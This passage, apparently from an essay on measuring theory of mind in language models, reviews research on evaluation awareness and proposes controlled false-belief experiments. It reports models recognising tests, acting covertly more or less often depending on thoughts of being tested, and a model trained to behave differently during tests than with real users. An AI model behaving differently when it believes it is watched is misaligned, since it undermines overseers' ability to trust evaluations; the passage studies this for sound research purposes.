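These studies show what models can do when asked. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking a model afterwards doesn't reveal whether it recognised the test while answering. A model's written reasoning gives only a lower bound on how often it recognises a test, and the rates vary widely. Li and colleagues report that in Anthropic's own tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from mentioning being tested in 20 per cent of cases to 80 per cent during training. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning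 Models* (2026), 11 of 15 models treated the task as a test less than 5 per cent of the time in every condition.

A model's internal activity provides a different kind of evidence from its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of each of six models, with an AUROC above 0.7. This doesn't prove that the models use the information. Millière and Buckner compare such classifiers to an instrument that may recover a word from the ripples made by throwing its block letters into a pond, even though the pond does not represent the word.

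Researchers also disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites one study in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which similar changes had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. An outside evaluator has already declined to give an assessment of one model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

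Most of this research concerns safety, and its results may not apply to social cognition. But stories about hidden marbles are easy to recognise as tests, and a model that recognises one may attend more closely to what each character knows. Suppose a model answers correctly 95 per cent of the time when it recognises a test and 70 per cent of the time when it doesn't. If it recognises 90 per cent of the test questions, it will score 92.5 per cent. If it mistakes 5 per cent of real conversations for tests, its accuracy in ordinary use will be about 71 per cent. A larger test would estimate the test score more precisely but wouldn't narrow the gap between that score and accuracy in ordinary use.

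Tests could also underestimate a model's ability if its answers are less careful when nothing depends on them. Either way, applying test results to ordinary use requires evidence that the model responds similarly in both settings. Researchers can get some of this evidence by measuring how recognisable their questions are as tests, and by comparing test results with responses to ordinary requests that require the same understanding of other people.

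### What outsiders can still find out

Outsiders can establish a good deal about a closed model if they record the version and date, use fresh questions and build in controls. They can also test whether performance depends on superficial details. Slater and colleagues, for example, set each of 120 goals in five places, from a hospital to a military base, changing the rooms and objects while keeping the problem the same.

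A researcher could adapt the goggles test by inventing a material called velm and telling a model in one chat that people behind it can see through it, and in another chat that they can't. Both chats would then give the same story, in which Nora stands behind a velm screen while Tom moves her keys from a bowl to a drawer. If the model tracks what Nora saw, it should predict that she will look in the drawer in the first chat and in the bowl in the second. Because the stories are identical, neither the familiar plot nor the wording of the question could explain the difference. The model might still be reacting to the phrase "see through", so the researcher would also convey the property indirectly, perhaps by mentioning that a guard behind a velm wall waved at a visitor.

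Success across many such variations would make it unlikely that the model relies on simple shortcuts, and would support predictions about similar cases. It would not show whether the model represents Nora's belief or only keeps a record of outdated information, because both processes could produce the same answers about her keys. The mechanism that handles beliefs, photographs and Python lists in two open-weight models might only keep such a record.

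Researchers with access to the model's internals could test these explanations by intervention. Millière and Buckner describe an account of causation on which one thing directly causes another if changing the first changes the second while everything else stays fixed. Researchers could change the activity that seems to represent Nora's view of the room and check whether the model's prediction changes too. They could also keep a fixed copy of the model and look for signs that it recognises a test while it is answering. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a study in which researchers trained a model to behave differently during tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during tests as it did with real users.

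Even with a complete account of the mechanism, people would still have to decide which mechanisms count as theory of mind. Results from an open-weight model also do not show that a closed model works the same way. Its developer can run these experiments on it, but outsiders cannot repeat them without the same access.
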